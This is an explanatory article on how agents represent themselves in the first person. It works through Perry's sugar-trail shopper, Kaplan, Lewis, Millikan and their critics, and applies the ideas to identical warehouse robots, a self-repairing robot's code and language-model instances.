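# First-person self-representation in AI agents and action on facts about themselves

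## What does it mean for an agent to represent itself?

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information and uses it to choose what to do. People, hens, warehouse robots and chess programs are all agents. Most agents carry some information about themselves as well as their surroundings. A robot may store its own battery level, and a language model may produce true sentences about the company that trained it. Research on self-representation concerns how such information comes to guide what the agent does. This research, much of which goes back to an example from 1979, draws on the philosophy of language and mind, robotics, logic and, more recently, experiments with language models.

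### The shopper with the torn sack

The philosopher John Perry, in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), describes following a trail of sugar along a supermarket floor. He pushed his cart down the aisle on one side of a tall counter and back along the other side, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, but he never caught up with the shopper. Then he realised that he himself was the shopper, so he stopped and rearranged the torn sack in his cart.

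He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. That belief was true, and he kept it. His wishes also stayed the same. He stopped because he gained a new belief, one he would express as "I am making a mess".

A new belief about a particular man, John Perry, would not by itself explain why Perry stopped. He tests this by replacing "I" with his name. If he had said "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess", that would explain his stopping only if he also believed that he was John Perry. A belief that de Gaulle was making a mess would explain it equally well if he believed he was de Gaulle. The name seems to explain his stopping because people normally know their own names, so listeners supply the missing belief without noticing.

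A more detailed description would not help either. Perry might think of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but he would still have to believe that he was that philosopher. If he had shaved that morning and gone to a different store, his belief about the bearded philosopher would be false, but his belief that he was making a mess would still be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) adds that everyone else in the store could have believed that John Perry was making a mess without checking their own carts.

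Perry then adds mirrors at the ends of the counter. The shopper sees a man with a leaking sack, fails to recognise himself, points and says truly, "He is making a mess." His belief is now directly about John Perry, without relying on a name or description (a *de re* belief). It does not make him stop, and he speeds up because the man in the mirror seems to be getting away. Sider, in the teaching handout *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, notes that amnesia would work as well as the mirror, because in both cases the shopper may already believe the proposition that he later expresses with "I".

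Perry explains the case by distinguishing what a person believes from the state the person is in when believing it. In front of the mirror and after the realisation, he believes the same thing of the same man, but he is in a different belief state. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" shares that second state, and we expect each of them to look into their own cart, although each has a belief about a different person. Anyone can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in the "I" state. According to Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, the received view is that such cases call for some change to standard theories of belief, though this view has its sceptics.

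### The terms

A first-person representation is one by which an agent thinks of itself as itself, as a person does with "I". Philosophers also call it de se ("about oneself"), David Lewis's term. A third-person description is a name or description, such as "John Perry" or "the shopper with the torn sack", that picks out an agent and that any other agent could use in the same way. A bridging belief has the form "I am F" and connects such a description to the agent who holds the belief, as the shopper's belief "I am the shopper with the torn sack" did.

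An action is self-dependent if whether an agent should take it depends on a fact about that agent. Examples are a shopper rearranging the sack in their own cart and a robot going for repair when it is leaking oil. Calling a cleaner to the sugary aisle is not self-dependent, because any shopper could sensibly do that, no matter who spilled the sugar.

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is, as distinct from beliefs about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the story of another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, who has many beliefs about what the world is like but lacks self-locating ones. Lingens is an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he reads, he does not know who or where he is until he is ready to say "I am Rudolf Lingens" and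 "This place is aisle five, floor six".

An indexical is a word whose reference shifts with the context of use, such as "I", "here" or "now". Perry calls an indexical essential when replacing it with a name for the same thing leaves an action unexplained. In *On Knowing Who I Am*, Perry (2023) says that his point was about what indexicals contribute to explanations, and that he never held them to be essential to thought and action themselves or supposed that brains are full of mental indexicals. So a first-person representation need not be a word or resemble one.

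### Having a fact, taking it personally, acting on it

An agent may have information that is in fact about itself, take that information to be about itself, and act on it. In everyday use, the term "self-knowledge" doesn't distinguish between these three things.

A person with amnesia can have one of the first two without the other. In the 2023 essay Perry adapts a case of Hector-Neri Castañeda's, in which a soldier, here Elwood Fritchey, performs heroic deeds in battle, then loses his memory and his dog tags and ends up in a military hospital where nobody can identify him. Reading through a list of missing soldiers, he learns that Elwood Fritchey comes from Broken Bow, Nebraska. This is true of him, but he still does not know where he comes from. But when a nurse brings in a tray of food, he knows at once that he is hungry and whose mouth the food should go into. People without amnesia can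 also fail to recognise that information is about them. A library might post the card numbers of its worst borrowers, and a professor might marvel at the record of number 1234567 without realising that the card is his.

What an agent does when it takes a fact to be about itself also depends on its circumstances and desires. Perry's 1979 paper describes responsible professors who have each said that their department meeting was starting. Those just down the hall get up and go, those across campus curse and feel guilty, and those on leave smile. They are all in the same belief state but act differently because their circumstances differ. Desires matter too, since a shopper who realised that the torn sack of sugar was his could keep pushing his cart if he cared nothing about the floor.

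Even a very simple agent can also act in ways that suit its own situation. A hen that sees a kernel of corn in front of her walks forward, pecks and feeds herself. Another hen in the same perceptual state makes the same movements and also feeds herself. Perry says both hens have "primitive self-knowledge", a term he uses broadly enough to include what snails have.

These differences affect how to interpret a test of a machine. Suppose robot 7 correctly reports that robot 7 has a low battery, then drives past the charger. The report shows that the robot has the information. It may have failed to stop because nothing in it connects "robot 7" with itself, or it may make that connection but rank its next delivery above charging. Neither the report nor the failure alone is enough to tell which explanation is right.

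### Character and content

The same words, or the same internal state, can be right for many agents and yet be about a different one each time. David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989) gives the standard account of how this is possible, which distinguishes two kinds of meaning. The content of an expression is what it contributes to what someone says on a given occasion. For "I" and "now", the content is just the referent. The character is the rule, set by linguistic convention, that determines the content in each context.

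A context includes at least an agent *a*, a time *t*, a place *p* and a possible world *w*, so one can write it as *c* = (*a*, *t*, *p*, *w*). Character is then a function from contexts to contents. For the two words that matter most here:

- the character of "I" takes *c* to *a*, the agent of the context;
- the character of "now" takes *c* to *t*, the time of the context.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* gives the example of Mary and John each saying "I am a philosopher". The sentence has the same character both times, but its content is that Mary is a philosopher when she says it and that John is when he does. If only Mary is a philosopher, she speaks truly and he does not. "I" refers to the speaker whatever the speaker believes. Kaplan observes that this holds even for someone who thinks he is somebody else. Elwood Fritchey's "I am hungry" therefore refers to Elwood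 Fritchey, even if Elwood could not say that it does.

Perry illustrates "now" with a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and believes all morning that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and he gets up when he comes to believe that the meeting starts now. At that moment "noon today" and "now" pick out the same time, so they have the same content. They differ in character because "noon today" picks out the same time all day, while "now" would have picked out nine o'clock if he had used it at nine.

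To keep believing the same content as time passes, the professor has to change his belief state from "the meeting will begin" to "it is beginning" to "it has begun". Perry matches these states with preparing, moving and apologizing. Rip Van Winkle, by contrast, woke after twenty years in the same belief state he had fallen asleep in, and most of his beliefs about himself, such as that he was a young man, had become false.

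The distinction between content and character also applies to the shopper. When Perry says "John Perry is making a mess" and "I am making a mess", the two sentences have the same content but different characters. Perry acknowledges that his distinction between belief states and things believed grew out of Kaplan's work, and Sider asks whether the "how" of believing is anything more than a character. Either way, the same state can occur in two agents and be about a different agent in each.

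That property is useful for machines that run identical programs. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) applies the idea to signals that artificial agents develop among themselves. It says a signal has this two-level structure if it reliably expresses the sender's state and its interpretation varies with who sent it. This criterion concerns communication, so a signal could meet it without helping to guide the sender's own actions.

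### Some vocabulary for machines

A knowledge base is a store of sentences, or equivalent data, that a program treats as true and can draw inferences from. A world model is an agent's internal account of its environment, which it uses to predict what will happen, such as where a moving trolley will be in two seconds. An action routine is code that performs an action, such as turning the wheels or closing a gripper, when another part of the program calls it. A policy is the rule that determines an agent's next action from what it has observed. If *h* is the agent's history of observations, the policy π gives the action π(*h*). Engineers write some policies by hand and train others.

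In a hypothetical warehouse, ten identical robots run the same policy. Each has the entry "robot 7 has a low battery" in its knowledge base, a world model that can predict that robot 7 will soon stop, and a routine for driving to the charger. Driving to the charger is a self-dependent action, and only robot 7 should take it, but the entry is the same in every robot.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. The system writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The network's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts to reduce the network's errors.

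In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which is full of the word "I", nearly always from people writing about themselves. In post-training, they use example dialogues or scores for its answers to train it further to behave as they want, usually as a helpful assistant. Post-training can also affect what a model tends to say about itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) wrote five sets of 1,200 short dialogues, each set based on a different answer to what the model's "I" refers to. They trained a separate version of each of their models on each set.

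When the model is in use, its operator can place a system prompt before the conversation. This text gives the model instructions and often states facts about it, such as its name. A chat template then turns the system prompt and the conversation into one sequence of tokens, with special markers that show where the system prompt and each user or assistant turn begin and end. The network continues the sequence from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Facts about the model and facts about the user therefore both reach the network as text in the same sequence.

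The weights are also distinct from an instance of the model. In Hao and Ho's usage, the weights are "the specific tensor of trained parameters" (a tensor is an array of numbers), while an instance is a particular running process together with its live context, the text it is working on. The same weights can run on many machines at once, each with a different conversation, and ending one of those processes does not change the weights.

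Under Kaplan's rule, "I" refers to the agent of the context. It is clear what that agent is for Mary and John, but for a language model there are several candidates. *The Artificial Self* (2026) lists the instance, the model and the persona (the character the model presents) among the coherent places to draw the boundary of the self. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation.

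### The questions for an artificial agent

Building a machine that acts on facts about itself raises three questions. The first is whether third-person descriptions can suffice, given enough detail and a suitable design, or whether the agent will always also need a representation of the form "I am F". The second is what makes an internal state, in a robot or a running language model, a first-person representation, meaning that agent's way of representing itself as itself. The third is the practical question of what sensors, memory, code or training a design must supply so that, of ten identical robots, the one with the low battery goes to the charger.

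## Is a third-person description of oneself ever enough for action?

If a good enough description could replace "I", robot 7 would need only a fuller entry about robot 7 in its knowledge base. Perry's 1979 paper gives the classic argument that adding description never helps. Most of his critics agree that the shopper with the torn sack lacked something, but they dispute whether it was specifically first-personal.

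### Perry's argument in steps

The shopper is one of three cases in Perry's paper. In another, a man who wrote a hiking guide is lost beside Gilmore Lake. He knows which trail leads out from Gilmore Lake, but he thinks he might be at one of two other lakes, so he stays where he is. He starts walking when he comes to believe "that is Gilmore Lake". Perry also imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. If each ticked every sentence in the book that they believed, they could tick the same ones.

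The argument runs as follows:

1. Beliefs and desires explain what people do. The shopper's desires did not change, so a change in his beliefs must explain why he stopped.
2. Believing that *a* was making a mess, where *a* is any name or description that fits him, would explain this only together with the belief "I am *a*". Replacing that "I" with another description *b* would require the belief "I am *b*", so adding descriptions never closes the gap.
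3. A belief directly about the man himself does not close it either, as the mirror case showed.
4. Making truth relative to a person and a time does not help, because other people can hold the resulting belief too.
5. So what he believed does not explain why he stopped. The explanation has to mention the state he was in when he believed it.

Relative truth does not solve the problem. The proposal is that "I am making a mess" expresses something that is true for a person *a* at a time *t* if and only if *a* is making a mess at *t*. The shopper believed that it was true for John Perry at that moment. But another customer could believe that too, as can anyone who reads the paper today, and none of them will look into their own cart. Even someone for whom the sentence is true at that time may believe that it is and still not act. Perry's tardy professor has written "My meeting starts now" on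 his board and has believed for hours that this is true for him at noon, yet when noon comes, he still sits there. To get up, he would have to believe that it is now noon, which is the belief the theory was meant to explain.

Someone could still hold that what people believe explains what they do by supposing that the shopper came to believe a private proposition, one that only he could express. Perry admits that he has no conclusive argument against private propositions, but he rejects them because he believes in a single common world. Even someone who accepts them would have to agree that no third-person description would have stopped the shopper, since other people can use a third-person description.

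### Saying "I" and having the thought

The argument does not show that thinkers need an inner word for "I". Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, says indexicals are essential for conveying certain information, not for having the belief that leads to action. When Jane dashes out of her office, telling her office-mate Fred that a committee meeting starts now, the word "now" lets Fred work out why she is leaving.

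Jane may not need an inner symbol for herself. A hen pecks at the corn in front of her without one, and a drinker who sees a full mug of beer on the table can reach for it in the same way. The same way of acting works for anyone with arms and lips, in another bar with another mug. Perry calls this property efficiency, and finds it hard to imagine mass production of any sort without it.

Perry's 1979 paper gives readiness to say "I am making a mess" as one criterion for being in the belief state, at least for articulate, sincere adults. Calado Barbosa and Perini-Santos (2022), in *For Their Eyes Only*, object that readiness to say something is readiness to perform a speech act, and people rearrange torn sacks without explaining themselves to anyone. In an example they borrow from Margaret Gilbert, Heinrich is out walking with Andrea when he remembers a doctor's appointment. He tells her because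 he owes her an explanation for breaking off their walk. If he were alone, he could just turn round. Fluent use of "I" is therefore weak evidence that a speaker will act on facts about itself, and a system that never uses the word might still act on such facts.

### Lewis's two gods

David Lewis, also writing in 1979, gave an extreme version of the problem. *Why Are Indexicals Essential?* (Prosser, 2015) retells his example, in which two gods know every proposition that is true of their world, and so know exactly which possible world they live in. They know where each god is and how each is related to everything else, but neither knows which of the two it is. No further fact about the world could help them, because they already know all such facts.

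Lewis's remedy was to treat believing something as self-ascribing a property, meaning taking oneself to have it. The usual view instead treats belief as a relation to a proposition, which is true or false of the world as a whole. On Lewis's account, the shopper self-ascribes the property of making a mess. Even someone who believes that grass is green self-ascribes a property, that of being in a world where grass is green.

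Centred worlds can model these properties. A centred world is a triple (*w*, *x*, *t*), where *w* is a possible world, *x* a marked individual and *t* a marked time. A property corresponds to the set of all triples in which *x* has that property at *t* in *w*. If the gods are A and B and their world is *w*, each god has two possibilities left open, (*w*, A, *t*) and (*w*, B, *t*). Whether an ordinary proposition is true does not depend on who is marked, so the set for that proposition contains both triples or neither, and learning it cannot rule out either one. Self-ascribing the property of being A rules out (*w*, B, *t*), because the set for that property contains (*w*, A, *t*) but not (*w*, B, *t*).

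The notation can express the gods' problem exactly but does not explain how they could solve it. God B, like god A, can know that the property of being A holds at (*w*, A, *t*). Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that ordinary structured propositions can express anything that sets of centred worlds can. In their view, Lewis's account depends entirely on self-ascription, which he does not adequately explain. Prosser accepts this criticism. De Ponte points out in *Demystifying the Myth* that Perry's account avoids the difficulty because it has no special attitude of self-ascription.

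### Prosser's regress

Prosser offers an explanation of what the gods lack. To act on something, an agent has to be sensitive to how that thing is related to it, for example whether it is near, to the left or light enough to lift. He imagines a creature that lives on a line and eats objects called Os by shooting out its tongue when an O is one metre away. An observer predicting the strike would normally have to compare the creature's position with the O's. The creature needs only one piece of information, such as the delay of an echo. If the echo travels at *v* metres per second, the creature can strike when the delay falls to 2/*v* seconds. It does not have to represent its own position, so Prosser calls its representation of the distance "first-person redundant".

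He then argues that action depends on representations of this kind. Let *R*(*S*, *o*) be an ordinary third-person representation that an agent *S* stands in relation *R* to an object *o*, and let *R*({*S*}, *o*) be a first-person redundant representation of the same fact.

1. Suppose *S* wants to act on *o* but has only *R*₁(*S*, *o*), such as "*o* is to *S*'s left".
2. Anyone else could have this representation. *S* is in the same position as another person who wants to make *S* act on *o*, and that person would have to do it by acting on *S*.
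3. To act on *S*, *S* needs to represent some relation that *S* bears to *S*. This is either *R*₂({*S*}, *S*) or *R*₂(*S*, *S*).
4. If it is *R*₂(*S*, *S*), *S* is again no better placed than anyone else and needs a further representation *R*₃, and so on.
5. The series ends only when *S* has a first-person redundant representation.

People rarely act on objects by first acting on themselves, but Prosser suggests that Ian Waterman may come close to doing this. At 19, Waterman lost all sense of touch and limb position below the neck, though he was not paralysed. He learned, with great difficulty, to compensate by watching where his limbs were.

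Prosser limits his conclusion to a class of actions that humans commonly perform. A god outside space might act just by specifying how the world should be, without representing any relation to the things it changed. He suspects that even this god would need some minimal awareness of itself as the one specifying, but his argument does not depend on that.

The regress ends with a state that leaves the agent out, such as "*o* is to the left", so it does not support the idea of an inner "I". It may also be able to end earlier than Prosser allows. His argument assumes that two agents with the same third-person representation are equally far from acting on it. But an engineer could connect robot 7's steering directly to entries of the form "the shelf is to the left of robot 7". Robot 7 would then turn left, while robot 3 could store the same entry and keep going straight. The regress would end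 with this connection between a description and the motors. If an overhead camera produced the entries by comparing two positions, they would not be first-person redundant in Prosser's sense, since they take two pieces of information. Prosser could reply that the connection makes the entry first-person redundant after all, but his requirement would then concern what the entry does in robot 7 rather than how much information it takes.

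### Millikan's active self-name

In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, Millikan draws a similar conclusion about people. She agrees that an agent's way of thinking of itself must be specially connected to its action, but she denies that it is indexical. Her own inner symbol, which she calls "@RM", stands for a person whose behaviour she can produce directly, and that connection to her abilities makes the symbol special.

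On Millikan's definition, an interpreter has to know the context of an indexical to work out its referent. Someone who receives a postcard with an illegible signature and the message "I am having a good time now" cannot understand it until they know who wrote it and when. @RM is Millikan's mental symbol for herself, and she never has to check whose head it is in before using it. For her, the symbol always refers to the same person, so it works like a proper name. The name "Ruth Millikan" also refers to that person, but if she had amnesia, it might not connect with her abilities.

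The rule that fixes what an indexical refers to also generally doesn't supply the relations that an agent needs. Suppose Alvin sends a card from Barcelona that reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome". His reader knows that Alvin wrote the word "I" and that she is holding the card, but she can't learn anything useful from these two facts about how to reach Alvin. Similarly, a shout of "here" in the dark is useless to someone who cannot tell where sounds come from.

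Millikan suspects that most intentions do not represent their owner. A honey bee's dance shows the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun, but no part of the dance stands for the hive or the sun, because the dance is never about any other hive or sun. A person's intentions likewise guide only that person's actions. She treats "now" the same way. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, the time of the splash represents the time of the danger, without a separate sign for the present.

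Millikan disagrees with Perry less than her title suggests, since neither thinks that action requires an inner indexical word. They disagree about Perry's claim that Kaplan's notion of character applies to thoughts as well as sentences. Millikan replies that a symbol shared by many heads would be indexical for an outsider reading those heads, such as God or a brain reader, but not for the thinkers themselves.

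### Just another pair of names?

Cappelen and Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), and Ofra Magidor, in a 2015 paper, are more sceptical. They see the shopper's case as an ordinary puzzle about two terms for one thing. Morgan's *Islands of Perspectival Thought* (2023) gives a parallel using Hesperus and Phosphorus, two old names for Venus. Someone wants to send a missile to Hesperus and knows how to get one to Phosphorus, but does nothing because they do not know that Hesperus is Phosphorus. We cannot swap the names when explaining this inaction, but nobody would conclude that thoughts about Hesperus are essential to action. Cappelen and Dever make the same point with Superman and Clark Kent. They hold that co-referring terms in general cannot replace one another in explanations of action, and that "I" is just one instance.

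These critics also describe actions that seem to involve no first-person attitude. In Magidor's example, an agent intends that Oxfam receive a donation and reaches into her pocket for a banknote, but has no intention about herself. Processes below the level of her thoughts determine the means, just as they determine how her shoulder blade moves. In a similar case from Cappelen and Dever, Herman saves a child, Nora, while thinking only about her.

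Donating to Oxfam is not a self-dependent action, because it makes no difference to the charity who gives the money. Suppose instead that all ten warehouse robots have the goal "robot 7 gets charged", and that low-level processes select the means. Robot 7 should drive to the charger, while the others should keep out of the way or perhaps tow it. Magidor's method can remove the first-person element from the goal, but the low-level processes must still be sensitive to which robot they are in, because they have to produce different behavior in robot 7 than in the others.

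### Corporations that act without an "I"

Cappelen and Dever later argued in *Acting Without Me* that action does not require first-person mental states, because corporations act and have none.

To support the claim that corporations act, they point out that people describe Apple as planning, lying and defending itself, and explain what it does by its reasons. A corporation's actions can even go against the wishes of everyone in it. In one of their examples, every member of Apple's board wants the price of the iPhone to rise, but each wrongly believes that the others hate them and will vote against whatever they vote for. So every member votes for a price cut, and Apple cuts the price.

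To show that Apple lacks first-person states, they go through several accounts of what such states are:

- If they represent things by where they are in relation to the thinker, Apple does not have them, since it may not even have a location.
- If they help an agent coordinate its body with nearby objects, Apple has no use for them, because it has no body in the normal sense.
- If they represent other things explicitly and the thinker only implicitly, it is unclear how anyone could find that difference in a corporation.
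- If they come from inward-directed sources such as the sense of where one's limbs are, Apple may have something similar, but it does not need it. It could read about its own profits in the *Wall Street Journal* and still act on them.

An obvious objection is that Apple acts only because its employees do, and they have first-person states. Cappelen and Dever answer that humans might have turned out to be built like corporations, with gnomes inside them that carry out orders to move an arm or a finger. The shopper's story gives a reason to attribute a special belief to the shopper, but not to his gnomes, which could be little computers or just neurons.

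The *Wall Street Journal* example still requires a link. Google's finance department can read the same report that Apple's profits have fallen, but only Apple should cut its budget. Something in Apple, perhaps a procedure in its accounts office, has to treat news about "Apple" as news about the company whose money it controls. Cappelen and Dever also imagine an Apple that never tracks information about itself. That company could still buy raw materials cheaply but could not respond to a fall in its own profits.

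They accept that if "first-person state" just means any state that produces action, then corporations have such states and need them. They find this philosophically uninteresting, but someone building a machine still has to supply those states.

### Perry's reply

Perry replied to Cappelen and Dever's 2013 book in *Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, which de Ponte quotes at length in defending him. He says he never claimed that indexicality in general is essential to explaining action, only that indexicals were essential in particular cases. Cappelen and Dever treat indexicals as his explanation, but he meant them as part of what needs explaining. His explanation is the distinction between what someone believes and how they believe it.

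He also accuses them of confusing opacity with cognitive significance. A context is opaque if swapping two terms for the same thing can turn a true sentence into a false one. Cognitive significance concerns how accepting a sentence affects someone's thinking and behaviour. If Perry replaces "I" with "John Perry" in "I am making a mess", the sentence remains true but no longer explains why he stopped.

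Cappelen and Dever could restate their claim in terms of cognitive significance, since swapping "Superman" for "Clark Kent" can also spoil an explanation. De Ponte replies that pairs of names can match only half of Perry's cases, those in which people think the same thing in different ways, and not those in which they think different things in the same way. An example of the second kind is Perry's character Heimson, who believes that he is David Hume. He and Hume would both say "I am Hume", but only Hume would be right. According to de Ponte, Cappelen and Dever set this case aside as irrelevant.

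Ten robots running the same program are like Heimson and Hume, because the same internal state can occur in all of them and be about a different robot each time. Nothing like this happens in the Superman example, so the sceptics' comparison with names is least helpful for machines of this kind. Perry does not address the corporate argument in his reply, but its conclusion poses little threat to his view, since he does not think agents need a special inner symbol to act.

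### "Now" without "I"

In a paper in *Ergo*, Morgan accepts that Magidor's donor acts without a first-person thought, but argues that nobody can act intentionally without a thought about the present as "now". Both sides of the debate usually assume that action requires both kinds of thought or neither.

Morgan's argument relies on two questions that he thinks must have at least a superficial answer whenever someone acts: why this person acted rather than someone else, and why they acted then rather than earlier or later. Knowing whose intention it was is enough to answer the first question. If the donor intends that Oxfam receive money, her intention can only lead to her own action, because one person's mental states cannot become someone else's. She could ask a friend to pay, but asking would still be her own action.

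The time at which someone has an intention does not similarly settle when they will act, because people often carry out an intention long after forming it. Suppose Morgan does a physiotherapy exercise at 12.03. An intention to do it at some time does not explain why he did it then. Nor does an intention to do it at 12.03, unless he also knows that it is now 12.03. Agents exist at many times and have to choose when to act, but they never have to choose which agent to be.

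If Morgan is right, a machine needs some way to register that the time for an action has come. A simple program can do this by comparing a stored time with a running clock and starting a routine when they match. On Millikan's view of the beaver's splash, the moment when the routine starts could itself represent the present, without a symbol for "now".

His argument about "I" helps less with self-dependent actions. The fact that the intention was the donor's explains why the donor was the one who acted, but not how an agent can tell that an action is right for it and wrong for others. Each of the ten robots could have its own goal of getting robot 7 charged, and robot 7 would still have to act differently from the other nine.

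### What each position would demand of a machine

Suppose all ten robots store the entry "robot 7 has a low battery". The positions differ over what else robot 7 would need.

| Position | What the machine needs | Example in robot 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Perry | A state that leads to suitable action in whichever machine is in it | A low-battery state that sends any robot in that state to the charger |
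| Lewis | A way to self-ascribe properties, in addition to its description of the world | Ruling out that it is one of the other nine robots |
| Prosser | Information about how things are related to it that does not require it to look itself up | A reading such as "charger two metres ahead" |
| Millikan | A self-name connected to its abilities, or a design that needs no symbol for the machine | An entry about "robot 7" that can start its own motors |
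| Cappelen and Dever; Magidor | States that produce the action, with no special first-person kind among them | A goal about robot 7's battery and low-level control that carries it out |
| Morgan | A way to register that the time to act is now | A clock or signal that starts the trip |

None of these positions implies that the entry would be enough. Even the sceptics need something that makes the entry send robot 7, but not the other nine robots, to the charger. Except for Lewis, whose notion of self-ascription leaves the mechanism open, they could all accept a machine with no symbol for "I", provided its sensors or internal connections produced this difference in behaviour. A more detailed description of robot 7 would not produce it, because the other nine robots could store that description too.

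## What makes a symbol inside a machine stand for that machine?

In *The roots of self-awareness*, Anderson and Perlis describe a robot in which a few lines of code connect its name to its motors. They use this example to define what it takes for a symbol to stand for the agent that uses it.

### A robot that is leaking oil

Anderson and Perlis's robot, JP-B4, is in the same position as Perry's shopper. It is leaking oil, sees oil on the floor and adds "Some robot is leaking oil" to its knowledge base. It then has to find out that it is the leaking robot and bring itself, rather than another robot such as KQ-C5, to the repair shop. Anderson and Perlis start with the trip to the shop. They assume the robot already has the entry `leaking_oil(JP-B4)` and leave until later the question of how its sensors could have produced it.

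Perry's example suggests that the robot also needs the entry "I am JP-B4", from which it could conclude "I am leaking oil". To see what that conclusion would do in a machine, suppose that JP-B4 has two rules:

- `leaking_oil(x) → needs_repair(x)`
- `needs_repair(x) and not at_location(x, RepairShop) → get_to_repair(x)`

Any name can take the place of *x*. Whatever leaks oil needs repair, and if something needs repair and is not at the shop, the robot runs the routine `get_to_repair` on it. The simplest version of that routine only tows things:

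```
get_to_repair(x):
    find(x)
    grab(x)
    tow(x, RepairShop)
```

If the robot concludes `leaking_oil(I)`, the rules pass the symbol "I" to this routine. The robot sets off to find something called "I" to grab and tow to the shop, and it will probably report that it cannot find I. Anderson and Perlis point out that it would be easy to build a robot with this fault. The robot has reached the same sentence that explained why Perry stopped, but the sentence does not make it do the right thing. The entry `leaking_oil(JP-B4)` would not help either, because the robot would go looking for JP-B4.

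The routine works once the programmers add a check for one name:

```
get_to_repair(x):
    if x is "JP-B4":
        go(RepairShop)
    otherwise:
        find(x), grab(x), tow(x, RepairShop)
```

The command `go` moves JP-B4 itself. In this version, `leaking_oil(JP-B4)` sends the robot straight to the shop, `leaking_oil(KQ-C5)` makes it fetch KQ-C5, and `leaking_oil(I)` still makes it search for `I`. A third-person name now plays the role that "I" plays for Perry. The name only selects the right branch of the routine. The command `go(RepairShop)` does not mention the robot, and which robot moves depends on which wheels the code controls.

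The robot could still use "I" as people do. Anderson and Perlis imagine giving it a language system that follows all the rules for the word. It would express `leaking_oil(JP-B4)` as "I am leaking oil", and if someone else said "I am tired", it would record that the speaker was tired. If asked why it was going to the shop, it would correctly answer "I am leaking oil", but the entry behind that answer would contain "JP-B4". A robot that had only the entry `leaking_oil(I)` would have no reason to go. But if it interpreted its own speech as it does other people's, it could say "I am leaking oil", store what it heard under "JP-B4" and drive to the shop.

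Following Millikan, they conclude that one should look at what a symbol leads an agent to do and "let language fall where it may". The symbol with the right connections is "I" for English speakers and "JP-B4" for this robot. Those connections affect inference as well as movement, because the robot can draw different conclusions from entries that contain different symbols.

### Three criteria for a self-representing token

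JP-B4 also needs symbols for other robots. If it stored every leak it saw under "JP-B4", it would drive to the shop alone whenever KQ-C5 was leaking. It uses "KQ-C5" and "JP-B4" in much the same way, to collect information and guide actions. The amount of information does not distinguish them either, because a fault could leave JP-B4 with more detailed information about KQ-C5 than about itself without making "KQ-C5" its symbol for itself.

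Anderson and Perlis therefore define a self-representing token by its role. A token *T* is a self-representation for an agent *A* if and only if:

1. *A* represents with *T*.
2. *T* represents *A*.
3. Whenever *A* acts on something under the description *T*, the thing *A* in fact acts on is *A*.

The third criterion concerns actions that have an object, such as towing, shaving or feeding someone. The phrase "under the description" matters because people can act on a thing without knowing everything it is. Oedipus killed an old man who had insulted him on the road, but he did not act under the description "my father", because he didn't know the man was his father. In JP-B4, acting under a description just means that the robot's intention has the token for that description in the object's place, as in "repair JP-B4".

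| Token and agent | Does the agent represent with it? | Does it represent the agent? | Do actions on it reach the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I", for John Perry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I", inside JP-B4 | Only if the robot stores facts under it | Only if those facts are about JP-B4 | No, the robot searches for "I" |
| "JP-B4", inside JP-B4 with the added check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The only bearded philosopher in the market", for John Perry | Yes | Yes | No, he looks for someone else |

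Perry can think about the only bearded philosopher in the market, and the description fits him, so it meets the first two criteria. But if he decided to stop that philosopher from making a mess, he would push his cart faster. If he decided to shave that philosopher and saw him in a mirror, he would put shaving cream on the glass. Anderson and Perlis say that staff at a rehabilitation centre told them about patients with brain damage who, when asked to put cream on their faces, put it on their reflections.

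Anderson and Perlis's answer therefore depends mostly on the third criterion. They do not offer a full theory of representation for the other two, and assume that "JP-B4" represents JP-B4. They add that part of representing a thing may be guiding action towards it, in which case the criteria overlap.

The third criterion also needs a qualification. It is clearer if it requires the token to lead to the agent without help from a further belief. Suppose Perry knows that he is the only bearded philosopher in the market. If he decides to stop that philosopher, he will stop his own cart, so the description seems to meet the unqualified criterion. But it leads to him only because he believes it fits him, and he could lose that belief or find that another bearded philosopher had come in. In a similar example about a philosopher with an itch, Anderson and Perlis specify that he does not know the description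 fits him. "JP-B4" meets the stricter criterion because the routine checks for the name directly.

### Renaming, copying and partial control

Suppose the robot's owners rename it LR-D6 but only paint the new name on its side. Nothing changes inside the robot, so its internal token "JP-B4" still meets all three criteria. But if a technician tells the robot "LR-D6 is leaking oil", it will store `leaking_oil(LR-D6)` and go looking for LR-D6. To apply the report to itself, it needs an entry linking the new name to "JP-B4", just as a person with amnesia needs to learn their own name.

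The owners could also change the token inside the robot. If they replace "JP-B4" with "LR-D6" throughout the knowledge base, the routines and the code that handles sensor readings, the robot will behave exactly as before. They could even use "I", since, as Anderson and Perlis say, the form of the symbol is arbitrary. But the entries and the routines must use the same token. If the owners change the knowledge base but forget the check in `get_to_repair`, the robot will store its leak under "LR-D6" and then set off to find LR-D6.

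Copying causes more trouble, though Anderson and Perlis do not discuss it. Their criteria can be applied to a second robot with the same kind of body and an exact copy of the program. In the copy, the check for "JP-B4" leads to a command that moves the copy's own wheels. If the copy springs a leak, its sensors will produce `leaking_oil(JP-B4)`, and it will correctly take itself to the shop. But if someone announces by radio that JP-B4 is leaking oil, meaning the original, both robots will go to the shop.

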